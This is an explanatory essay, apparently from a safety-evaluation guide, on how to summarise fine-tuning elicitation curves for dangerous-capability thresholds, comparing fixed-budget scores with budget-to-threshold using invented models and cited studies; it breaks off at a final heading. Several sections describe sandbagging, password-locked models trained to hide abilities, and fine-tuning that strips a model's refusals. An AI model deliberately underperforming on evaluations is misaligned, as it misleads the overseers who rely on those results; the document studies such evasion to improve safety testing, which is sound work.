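# Summarising elicitation curves for dangerous-capability thresholds

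## Elicitation curves and the decision they must inform

An elicitation curve plots how well a language model does a task against the effort spent drawing that ability out. The effort here is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of the task. These curves matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, because the developer or regulator usually has to make a yes-or-no decision from the curve.

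The yes-or-no decision concerns a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability, usually stated in words, at which a policy requires action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with such thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which crossing a threshold triggers stronger security and tighter controls on deployment.

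A test, however, produces a score, so evaluators use their judgement to pick a cut-off score that stands in for the capability threshold. A model that scores 0.61 against a cut-off of 0.60 has passed it, but the cut-off is an unreliable proxy, partly because the threshold itself is often loosely worded. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of automating attacks on well-defended targets, and notes that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. In a policy text reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold for some worrying capabilities was "not clear at present". Test results can also differ from a model's behaviour outside the test environment. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose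 AI models, uses the term "external validity" for results that are good enough to serve as a proxy for that behaviour, and asks developers to document where the two diverge.

### Why evaluators fine-tune before they judge

The simplest test is to put questions to the model and mark the answers. This can badly understate what the model can do, since ordinary prompting may not bring out an ability it has. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can start from identical scores although one has the ability in latent form and the other lacks it. A little data and computing power may bring out the latent ability, perhaps even for people with few resources, while the other model has to be taught, which takes more of both. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure of how much a model learns in training,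 reports that the information required in the two cases differs by orders of magnitude.

Evaluators therefore train a model before judging its capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European code requires its signatories to use elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, that are at least state of the art and that match the capabilities of potential misuse actors. A single score can't meet the second condition, because potential misusers differ in how much they can spend and a score after fine-tuning describes only one level of spending. Evaluators can instead measure at several levels and join the points into a curve.

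### Password-locked models

It is hard to check whether fine-tuning brings out all of a model's ability, because nobody knows how able the model was to begin with. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password was a known ceiling. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

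In the coding version, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) imitated one with about 1 billion, and the demonstrations used to unlock it came from GPT-4. The other main tasks were mathematics problems, critiques of faulty code, and multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The researchers kept separate problems for locking, elicitation and validation, and used three random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices, such as the order of the data.

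On the tasks that call for a long answer, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, possibly because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below its own full performance, often far below, however many demonstrations it saw. An elicitation curve can therefore flatten out well below what the model can do, and an evaluator who sees only the curve could mistake that plateau for the model's limit.

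It is less clear how far this carries over to abilities that nobody hid deliberately. In a toy task, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to elicit than those a researcher has just trained into a model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used this design in an exercise where one team had to find the deliberately underperforming models among five. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both locked models. In one of them, it raised the score on a set of computer-security exercises by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Some honest models improved as well, one by 10 points on graduate-level science questions.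 Improvement after fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable sign of sandbagging, but this matters much less for a threshold decision, since a misuser can draw out an ability with one demonstration whether or not anybody had hidden it. Taylor and colleagues repeat the warning that locked models may be easier to elicit than real cases. More recently, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports on eleven password-locked models, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a version whose makers also altered its internal representations to try to make it harder to unlock.

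### What goes on the horizontal axis

The budget is the amount of effort spent on elicitation, in a stated unit (labelled examples, training steps, compute or money). A curve also assumes a particular recipe, meaning the complete fine-tuning procedure with its method, learning rate (how far each step moves the model), batch size (how many examples go into each step), schedule and stopping rule. The same model gets a different curve under a different recipe, and the curve moves somewhat even if only the random seed changes.

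The choice of axis unit deserves more care than it usually gets. The single demonstration that unlocked so much in the password study was shown to the model at least 256 times. For small sets of *k* examples, Greenblatt and colleagues tried 256/*k*, 512/*k* and 1,024/*k* passes through the data and kept whichever gave the best average test score. One demonstration and 256 demonstrations are therefore far apart on an axis of examples but nearly together on an axis of training steps.

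Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show how much the choice of x-axis can matter. They trained models on step-by-step reasoning for 51,200 steps, one example per step, and varied the number of distinct examples. They averaged scores over two mathematics competitions and a science test. One model reached 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 examples and 17% after a single pass through 51,200. Part of the gap arose because the single-pass models often ran on without finishing an answer. The learning rate was tuned on the single-pass run, which if anything should have favoured that run. A plot against training steps would place both results at the same budget, 22 points apart, while a plot against distinct examples would show scores falling as the data grows.

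Equal training steps do not mean equal compute when models differ in size, because each step takes more arithmetic on a larger model. A less familiar axis for an elicitation curve is the number of parameters that training may alter. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses this measure and reports that training 10 to 100 parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

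Labelled examples also differ from steps and compute in that an evaluator can reuse them with another seed or recipe, while each new run requires more steps and compute. Suppose an evaluator trains on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, drawing each smaller set from the largest and making one pass over each set. This requires 10,000 labelled examples and 11,110 example passes. With three seeds, it requires 33,330 passes but no more labels. Likewise, a misuser whose first attempt fails needs more computing time for a second attempt, but no new labels. A budget of "1,000 examples" is therefore incomplete without the number of runs it allows.

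Money looks like the natural common unit, since it can pay for labels and compute alike. But a price does not determine what the buyer gets. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this with invented prices, 1 dollar for a high-quality label and 10 cents for a weak one produced by a small model. They fine-tuned a larger model on yes-or-no classification tasks, first on the weak labels and then on the good ones, and looked for the best split at each budget. Averaged over five tasks, it went as follows:

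- up to 64 dollars, the best use of the money was to buy weak labels only;
- from 256 dollars to just under 1,024, a mixture did best;
- from 1,024 dollars upwards, only high-quality labels were worth buying.

A budget of 257 dollars buys 257 good labels, 2,570 weak ones, or a mixture. In a table of results on three of the tasks, the best mixture at that budget was about nine-tenths weak (roughly 135 good labels and 1,200 weak ones) and reached 77% accuracy. The boundaries are not sharp, and in the same table a minority of weak labels still helped at 1,025dollars. They would also shift with the prices, which the authors chose arbitrarily.

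The elicitation method also affects accuracy when the budget is fixed. With 65 dollars, plain fine-tuning reached 70% accuracy, and adding two worked examples to each prompt raised it to 75%. Mallen and Belrose count both the labels they train on and the labels they use to decide when to stop. Greenblatt and colleagues count only the training demonstrations, although they also used marked answers to choose the number of passes. Two curves with "labels" on the axis may therefore not be counting the same things.

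### Two invented models

No published study seems to directly compare the usual ways of summarising these curves on dangerous-capability tests, so the worked examples below use two made-up models fine-tuned with the same recipe. The budget is the number of labelled examples, and the score runs from 0 to 1.

| Labelled examples | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
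| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Between two neighbouring points the score is linear in the logarithm of the budget, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width on the graph. If the curve passes through score $s_1$ at budget $b_1$ and score $s_2$ at budget $b_2$, the score at a budget $b$ between them is

$$s(b) = s_1 + (s_2 - s_1)\,\frac{\log b - \log b_1}{\log b_2 - \log b_1}.$$

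At 316 examples, halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic scale, Model A scores 0.54 and Model B scores 0.425. Model A reaches most of its highest score with few examples and then hardly improves. Model B starts with a low score but keeps improving, and the two curves cross a little before 1,000 examples.

Evaluators commonly use three rules to reduce an elicitation curve to one number. The fixed-budget score is the height of the curve at a budget the evaluator chose in advance. The budget to threshold is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches the cut-off. The area under the curve is the score summed or averaged over a range of budgets.

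## Performance at a fixed budget

The fixed-budget score, $s(b^*)$, is a vertical cut through the elicitation curve at the chosen budget $b^*$. A model reaches the cut-off $c$ when

$$s(b^*) \ge c.$$

Curves don't always rise, however, as the results of Kopiczko and colleagues showed. A misuser who can afford 10,000 examples is free to use only 1,000 if that works better, so what matters is the best score at any budget up to the limit:

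$$S(b^*) = \max_{b \le b^*} s(b).$$

Finding the best stopping point requires marked answers, which should also count towards the budget. The curves for the hypothetical Models A and B rise throughout, so $S$ equals $s$ for each model.

The rule's main advantage is that decision-makers often want to know whether someone with known resources could get the model to do a certain thing, and the rule addresses that question directly. It also always produces a number. A model that never reaches the cut-off still has a score at 1,000 examples, but its budget to threshold is unknown.

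Another argument for the rule is that the evaluator has to test only one budget. How much work this saves depends on the budget. The four-point curve described earlier takes 33,330 example passes. Testing only at 1,000 examples, with three seeds, takes 3,000 passes and a tenth of the labels. Testing only at 10,000 examples takes 30,000 passes, and the three smaller budgets add only 11% to that, so an evaluator who tests at 10,000 has little reason not to measure the whole curve.

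With a cut-off of 0.60, the two invented models come out as follows.

| Budget (labelled examples) | Model A | Model B | Models that reach 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | neither |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.85 | both |

The verdict is different in every row, and because the curves cross, the order of the models changes too.

Since $S$ can't fall as the budget grows, a model that reaches the cut-off at 1,000 examples also reaches it at any larger budget, and a model that misses it at 10,000 also misses it at any smaller one. A small budget is therefore better for showing that a model is dangerous, and a large one for showing that it is safe. Showing safety is harder, because a low score may only mean that the recipe was poor, as it did for the password-locked models trained on weak demonstrations.

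### Anthropic's 1% clause

Anthropic (2023) set a fixed budget in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model belonged to the third level, ASL-3, if it could do either of two things, immediately or after post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. Post-training here meant the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of, including fine-tuning, tools, prompt engineering and scaffolding (software built around a model to guide its work).

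One of the two things was to substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. The other was to show early signs of autonomous self-replication, which Anthropic defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. The self-replication test is a complete fixed-budget rule because it has both a budget, 1% of training cost, and a cut-off, 0.50. The misuse test has the same budget but no numerical cut-off. Because both tests cover what a model can do "immediately, or with" further training, they use the best score up to the budget, as in the formula for $S$.

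Anthropic was considering the case where someone steals the model and fine-tunes it. It expected that 1% of the training cost would almost certainly be enough to remove the model's safety training, so the level was meant to describe what the model knew and could do, whether or not it would refuse.

A test budget set as a percentage of training cost is easy for the developer to calculate and requires no knowledge of attackers, but for that reason it doesn't reflect what attackers can spend. One per cent of a $10 million training run is $100,000, and 1% of a $1 billion run is $10 million, but a thief's budget doesn't depend on what the stolen model cost to train. If the developer learns to train an equally able model for half the cost, the test budget halves while the thief's budget stays the same.

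Anthropic dropped the figure in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it was replaced with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, out of concern that specific methods become outdated as research moves on. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), asked researchers to show that they couldn't elicit sufficiently useful results with enough resources to extrapolate to "realistic attackers". It covered techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. It also left some headroom in case somebody stole or modified the model in the months after testing.

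Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, sets no elicitation budget. It describes its thresholds in words, and for chemical and biological weapons it separates them partly by who the user is. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, for example a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. That money would fund the whole weapons programme, and the policy doesn't specify how much would go on fine-tuning.

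I think this is a trade-off, since the newer wording is closer to the actual threat but an outsider can no longer calculate whether a test was big enough.

A precisely stated budget doesn't show whether the evaluator used it well. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes a review of the first year under the policy, when the 1% clause still applied. Anthropic reported there that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

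### Eight GPU-hours of attack capability

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines what an imagined attacker could achieve with eight hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, at a cost of less than 36 dollars. The attacker could use no outside help, such as a stronger model. The agent ran on an open model with 32 billion parameters and was tested on 36 security exercises from a competition for high-school students.

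Before any improvement, the agent solved 58% of the exercises (about 21) in a single attempt. Within the budget, the researchers raised this score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81% (about 29 exercises).

Wei and colleagues compared five ways to use the compute. Three use it during the attack, to make more attempts, make longer attempts or revise the prompt between attempts. The other two use it beforehand, to fine-tune the model on its own successful solutions or to redesign the scaffolding. Revising the prompt worked best. The preparatory methods took a lot of compute for so small a budget, because the attacker first has to build a practice set and then run repeated searches and evaluations. At small budgets, a score that comes from fine-tuning alone may therefore understate what somebody could do with the same compute.

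The comparison also involves two different measures. The baseline is pass@1, the chance of solving an exercise in one attempt. Where the attacker can reset the target and try again, the improved scores count success in any of several attempts. For plain repeated attempts, if the agent solves an exercise in $m$ of $n$ runs, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

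For the same model, an exercise solved in 3 of 12 runs has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@4 of about 0.75. Pass@4 is a reasonable measure when failed attempts have no consequences, as when someone analyses a program on their own computer, but not when a login page locks the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore draw separate curves for the two situations, and the large gains appear mainly in the curve that allows retries.

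Fine-tuning on only 33 successful solutions for five passes improved the score on new exercises at every number of attempts. Ten passes gave a better single-attempt score on the practice set, but the model's answers became less varied, and it did worse when it had many attempts. The best amount of fine-tuning depends on how many attempts the attacker gets afterwards, so a fixed-budget score should specify both.

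Wei and colleagues chose eight hours because it was a very small budget. They also had policy in mind, citing California's SB-1047, a vetoed bill that covered models fine-tuned within a specified amount of compute. The exact budget hardly matters for their argument, since an attacker with more money could do at least as well. A test at this budget would be much less useful as evidence of safety. If the score had stayed at 0.58, we would have learned almost nothing about what an attacker with 10,000 dollars could do.

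### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI considered a much larger budget when it prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anybody can download and fine-tune. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a high compute budget, for example seven figures in US dollars, which is more than 27,000 times the $36 in the study of security agents.

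They took a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two gpt-oss models, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. One part of the training removed its refusals. Another, in which the model had a web browser, aimed for the highest possible scores in biology. A third aimed for the same in cybersecurity, using 264 exercises.

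The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" capability threshold in both fields, so o3's scores in effect served as the cut-off. On the four main biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On a further set of tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, training improved the score on professional-level exercises slightly, within the margin of error, and gpt-oss stayed below o3. On simulated networks, which require many chained steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

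Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, though often by a small margin or one within the noise. But they didn't fine-tune the other three, so this compares one model at a large budget with three at a budget of zero. They acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' worst case. The error is on the cautious side for OpenAI's purpose, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it probably was, but it also makes the comparison of little use for ranking the four models.

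The amount of effort is less clear than the results. The seven-figure budget describes the imagined attacker, and the main text of the paper doesn't give the number of training steps or GPU-hours that OpenAI used. The paper shows that the score on one biology test rose during training, but readers can't tell what budget in dollars the final score corresponds to. This weakens the study as a fixed-budget test, because "we tried hard and stayed below o3" is much harder for others to check than "an attacker with a million dollars would stay below o3".

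The same budget might also produce better results with other methods. Wallace and colleagues note that the training sets were small, the scaffolding was simple, and the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data could be restored. For cybersecurity, they tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points, so a large missed gain is less likely there but still possible.

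### The budget may be arbitrary

Neither the 1% nor the eight-hour figure is based on measurements of what attackers spend. This matters because scores may change quickly around the chosen budget. With 1,000 examples, Model B reaches the cut-off and leads Model A by 0.02, but with 800, neither model reaches it and A leads by 0.572 to 0.566.

Choosing a budget takes judgement, but so does choosing a cut-off, and people can use evidence to argue about a budget because attackers have to pay for labels and compute. Estimating attackers' budgets is part of threat modelling. An evaluator can also check how much the choice matters by testing at half and double the budget. For a budget of 1,000 examples, this means testing at 500 and 2,000. Between those two points, Model A rises only from 0.556 to 0.586, while Model B rises from 0.495 to 0.675, so doubt about the attacker's budget is a serious problem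 for Model B and a minor one for Model A. The check takes 3,500 passes per seed instead of 1,000, because it needs separate runs at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples.

A budget also goes out of date, because the same money buys more as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve, so tests need to be repeated. The 2023 policy required a new evaluation every three months for this reason, as well as after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also accounts for better methods. Anthropic later lengthened the interval to six months, after finding that the shorter one pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones.

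### A score twice as high has no fixed meaning

At 100 examples, Model A scores 0.50 and Model B 0.25. The ratio between these scores depends on which questions are in the test, so it doesn't mean that A is twice as capable. Suppose the test has 100 questions, including 20 easy ones that both models answer correctly. Without those 20, A has 30 right out of 80 and B has 5, so A's score is six times B's. Relative gains have the same weakness. An agent that starts at 0.58 can't improve by more than 72%, while one that starts at 0.10 could improve by 900%.

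The same score can also mean different things on different tests. In the gpt-oss study, the human expert baseline was about 20% on long-form questions about biological threats, 54% on finding errors in laboratory protocols and 80% on a multiple-choice test of practical know-how. A model that scored 50% on all three would be far above the experts on the long-form questions, slightly below them on the protocols and far below them on the know-how test.

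This matters less for a threshold decision, because the evaluator only has to know whether the score is above or below the cut-off, and an expert baseline can give that cut-off some meaning. It matters more when judging how far a model is from the threshold, or how much worse one model is than another. A gap of 0.10 could be nearly closed or very hard to close, and the score alone doesn't show which. This is one argument for measuring budgets instead of scores.

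### A small budget can give a verdict too early

With 10 labelled examples, Model A scores 0.30 and Model B scores 0.10. Both are below the cut-off, and so would a third model be if it could never learn the task. The rule classifies all three the same way, although B reaches 0.85 with enough data.

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's model scored 0 on long-form questions about biological threats at a fine-tuning budget of zero, because it refused to answer them. After extra training, it scored above the expert baseline. The first score was therefore a very poor measure of the model's ability.

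A low score at a small budget correctly describes what an attacker with only that budget could get from the model. But people tend to mistake capability results for facts about the model itself, and a published verdict of "below the threshold" can easily be repeated without the budget it applies to.

A larger budget doesn't always help, either. The scores of 0% on the simulated networks came after training meant to represent a wealthy attacker, so the test may have been too hard to separate one model from another. Wallace and colleagues looked for signs of partial ability by giving hints and reading the failed attempts, which mostly showed general problems such as poor time management and trouble with tools. For the professional-level exercises, they fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to reach 75%. They thought this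 might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline but might deter one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Another precaution is to set the cut-off low enough to give a warning before the model reaches the capability threshold. In 2023, Anthropic planned for its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which capabilities would become a real concern. It dropped that figure in version 2.0 of its policy because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

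## Budget needed to reach the threshold

Instead of fixing the budget and reading off the score, an evaluator can fix the score and read off the budget. The budget to threshold is a horizontal cut through the elicitation curve at the height of the cut-off $c$:

$$T(c) = \min\{b : s(b) \ge c\}.$$

A small $T$ is bad news, since it means that somebody can draw out the dangerous ability cheaply. The two invented models give these budgets, in labelled examples:

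| Cut-off | Model A | Model B | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 56 | 373 | A, by a factor of 6.6 |
| 0.55 | 422 | 720 | A, by a factor of 1.7 |
| 0.60 | 10,000 | 1,000 | B, by a factor of 10 |
| 0.70 | not within 10,000 | 2,512 | B, by a factor of almost 4 or more |

At 0.60, both models reach the cut-off exactly at a measured budget. The other figures need interpolation. Solving the earlier straight-line formula for the budget gives

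$$T(c) = b_1\left(\frac{b_2}{b_1}\right)^{(c - s_1)/(s_2 - s_1)}.$$

Model A scores 0.30 with 10 examples and 0.50 with 100. A cut-off of 0.45 is three-quarters of the way from 0.30 to 0.50, so interpolating on a log scale for the number of examples gives $T = 10 \times 10^{0.75} \approx 56$ examples.

The straight line is an assumption. For Model B and a cut-off of 0.55, the measurements show only that 100 examples are too few and 1,000 are enough. Drawing the line through the log-odds of the scores (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) moves the crossing only from 720 examples to 731. The estimate could be much further off if the curve stays flat and then jumps, because the jump could come at 150 examples or at 950 and still fit both measurements.

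### Sample complexity

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, introduced this rule for pretrained representations, the numerical descriptions of text or images that an already trained network produces. They trained a small predictor on top of each representation and asked how many labelled examples it needed. Their $\varepsilon$-sample complexity is

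$$\min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $L(n)$ is the predictor's expected loss on new data after training on $n$ examples, averaged over the training sets the researcher might have drawn. Loss measures error, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss that counts as solving the task. Accuracy can replace loss, with a target such as 95%, as long as it doesn't fall as $n$ grows.

Whitney and colleagues objected that a test at a fixed budget always produces a ranking, even when no representation has solved the task. If the test sets a target instead, the researcher can report that the data ran out before a representation reached it. This happened to all three representations in one of their experiments, where the data ran out at 60 examples. They accepted that a fixed-budget score may be the reasonable choice when only a fixed set of data will ever be available.

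Their advice on choosing the target is harder to apply to dangerous-capability tests. They suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as $\varepsilon$, which guarantees that the target is reachable. In a dangerous-capability test, the threshold has to be set where the capability becomes dangerous, and the model may never reach it.

They also describe a search that makes $T$ more precise by finding the interval in which the curve crosses the cut-off and then subdividing it. For Model B and a cut-off of 0.55, the crossing lies between 100 and 1,000 examples. If B follows the straight line, runs at 316, 562 and 750 examples score 0.43, 0.51 and 0.56, which narrows the interval to between 562 and 750. This takes 1,628 further passes per seed and no new labels. However, the search can choose the wrong interval at any step if scores near the cut-off vary from seed to seed.

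### Curves that fall again

The search works only if the curve keeps rising. Donoway and colleagues list several ways further training can make a model worse. The learning rate may be so high that the model oscillates, training may continue well past the point of best performance on new data, or the model may memorise its examples instead of learning the general pattern.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a fall in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They deleted whole layers from small language models and fine-tuned them to repair the damage. In SmolLM2, the ability to call software tools returned to 93% of its original level in runs of 1 million tokens (words or parts of words), but to only 77% in runs of 4.48 million.

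Suppose a model scores 0.50 with 100 examples, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.55 with 10,000. An evaluator who tests only at 10,000 would conclude that the model falls short of a 0.60 threshold, although its curve crosses 0.60 at about 681 examples.

The remedy is to use the best score so far, $S(b)$. Researchers do the same when they compare optimisation programs, which search for the lowest value of a function. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) records the best value a program has found so far and counts the function evaluations until that value first passes the target.

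When scores are noisy, the best score so far is partly luck. Suppose a model's true score stays at 0.55 and each test uses 275 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. A single test then has about a 5% chance of reaching 0.60. Over ten budgets, with fresh questions at each, the chance of reaching it at least once is about 39%. An evaluator can avoid most of these false alarms by choosing the best version on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

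### "Ten times cheaper"

Hansen and colleagues argue that the horizontal cut is better than the vertical one because it allows statements such as "ten times faster". Scores can't be compared as ratios in this way, but budgets can because they have a true zero and equal units. Ten times as many evaluations is ten times as much work, whatever the function. They also want a measure whose values vary widely. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, for instance, Model A's budget grows tenfold while its score changes by only 0.02.

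Changing the scoring does not change $T$, provided the evaluator adjusts the cut-off to match. Removing the 20 easy questions in the earlier example turns a score $s$ into $(s - 0.2)/0.8$, so the cut-off of 0.60 becomes 0.50. Model A still needs 10,000 examples and Model B still needs 1,000.

The argument is weaker when the cut-off is a proxy. In optimisation, the target is a value of the quantity the user wants to reduce, whereas a cut-off score only stands in for a capability threshold. Model B needs a tenth as many training examples as Model A to reach a score of 0.60, but it needs a tenth as many to become dangerous only if the danger begins at 0.60. If the danger began at 0.58, B would need 877 examples and A 1,000, a 12% difference. If it began at 0.55, A would need fewer than B. An evaluator who can't say whether the right cut-off is 0.55 or 0.60 therefore can't say which model needs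 fewer examples to become dangerous.

Small changes in the cut-off affect Model A's required budget most, because its curve is nearly flat between 0.58 and 0.60. Raising the cut-off across that range multiplies A's budget by ten, whereas raising it from 0.60 to 0.62 multiplies B's by only 1.2.

If one model needs $r$ times as many examples as another to reach every score, the ratio of their budgets is $r$ at every cut-off. On the logarithmic scale, one curve is then a copy of the other shifted sideways. Evaluators can check for this by computing $T$ at several plausible cut-offs, and a single factor is worth quoting only if the resulting ratios roughly agree.

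Hansen and colleagues can also set targets without first deciding what a score means. They choose a budget and take the easiest target that a reference algorithm doesn't reach, on average, within that budget. An evaluator could similarly use an existing model as the reference. If Model A scores 0.58 with 1,000 examples and Model B matches this with 877, B needs slightly fewer examples to reach that level. This comparison bears on the capability threshold only if somebody has already judged the reference model, as OpenAI had judged o3 before comparing gpt-oss with it.

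The ratio also depends on the unit, since using far fewer labels may not reduce the number of training steps, as in the password study. A tenfold difference doesn't always matter to a misuser, who may find 100 examples as easy to obtain as 10.

### When the budget is a number of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how many parameters training must alter to close a given share of the performance gap between the original model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap, while closing 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship across task formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

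An invented example shows how quickly the last part of such a curve becomes expensive. Suppose the share of the gap that $p$ parameters close is

$$g(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (100/p)^{0.64}},$$

so that 100 parameters close half of the gap and 10,000 close 95%. Closing 90% then takes about 3,100 parameters, and closing 99% takes about 130,000. The last four percentage points multiply the budget by 13. A statement that an ability is "cheap to elicit" therefore needs the target attached.

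A target set as a share of the gap also differs from a cut-off score, because the score it requires depends on each model's gap. Suppose fine-tuning can raise one model from 0.10 to 0.40 and another from 0.10 to 0.90. Closing 95% of the gap brings them to 0.385 and 0.86. The first model never reaches a cut-off of 0.60, while the second reaches it after closing only 62.5% of its gap.

Altering 10 parameters takes nearly as much computing time as altering 10,000, because each training step still runs the whole model. The number of altered parameters is therefore a better indicator of how little information is enough to bring out an ability than of how much computing time the attack needs. *Bits That Count*, using its own measure, similarly reports that a few bits of information in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance.

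Donoway and colleagues argue that the number of examples doesn't cleanly separate a latent ability from a newly taught one, since both improve with more data. A small $T$ therefore doesn't prove that the ability was already there. As with sandbagging, the distinction between latent and newly taught abilities matters little for a threshold decision.

The parameter counts are upper bounds on the minimum, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer. The same goes for any measured budget to threshold. If $T_r(c)$ is the budget that recipe $r$ needs, the cheapest possible attack costs

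$$T^*(c) = \min_r T_r(c) \le T_r(c).$$

When an evaluator reaches the cut-off with 720 examples, a misuser with a better recipe may need only 300.

### Why the two cuts give the same verdict

The fixed-budget score and the budget to threshold look like rival rules, but on a yes-or-no question they can't disagree. With the best score so far, $S(b)$, the following holds for any budget $b$ and cut-off $c$:

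$$T(c) \le b \quad\text{exactly when}\quad S(b) \ge c.$$

To see why, suppose first that $T(c) \le b$. The model scores at least $c$ at budget $T(c)$, so its best score at budgets up to $b$ is also at least $c$. Now suppose that $S(b) \ge c$. Then the model scores at least $c$ at some budget no larger than $b$. Since $T(c)$ is the smallest budget at which it does so, $T(c) \le b$.

With a budget of 1,000 and a cut-off of 0.60, for example, Model B passes both rules and Model A fails both. The two rules are equivalent only if the score rule uses the best score so far. The made-up curve that fell to 0.55 at 10,000 examples has a $T$ of 681, so it passes a test on $T$ with a limit of 10,000 but fails a test on the raw score at that budget.

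The two rules give different margins. Model A with 1,000 examples and Model B with 100 would both need exactly ten times their budget to reach the 0.60 cut-off, but A scores 0.02 below it and B scores 0.35 below. For someone worried that attackers will spend more than expected, the budget margin is the relevant one, and it is the same for both models. Model A is much more alarming if the worry is that the cut-off is slightly too high or the test is noisy, because the score margin then matters more.

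For a single run, reaching the threshold within the budget limit is equivalent to meeting the threshold at that limit. This equivalence does not hold for averages across random seeds. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the limit is 1,000 examples. If one run reaches the threshold with 200 examples and another with 1,400, the average budget is 800, which is within the limit. But at 1,000 examples the runs might score 0.62 and 0.40, an average of 0.51, which is below the threshold. An evaluator who reports averages has to say whether they averaged budgets or scores.

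*Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same difficulty for search algorithms. It describes a method for turning results about budgets into results about scores, which works when the budgets of individual runs cluster tightly around their average. The paper recommends the horizontal cut partly because it makes proofs easier, which is irrelevant to an evaluator who measures curves by experiment. It also points out that a single $T$ gives no information about the rest of the run, whereas the budgets for a series of targets describe how it progressed. This applies to elicitation curves too, since the values of $T$ at every cut-off contain the same information as $S$, with the axes exchanged.

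### Runs that never reach the cut-off

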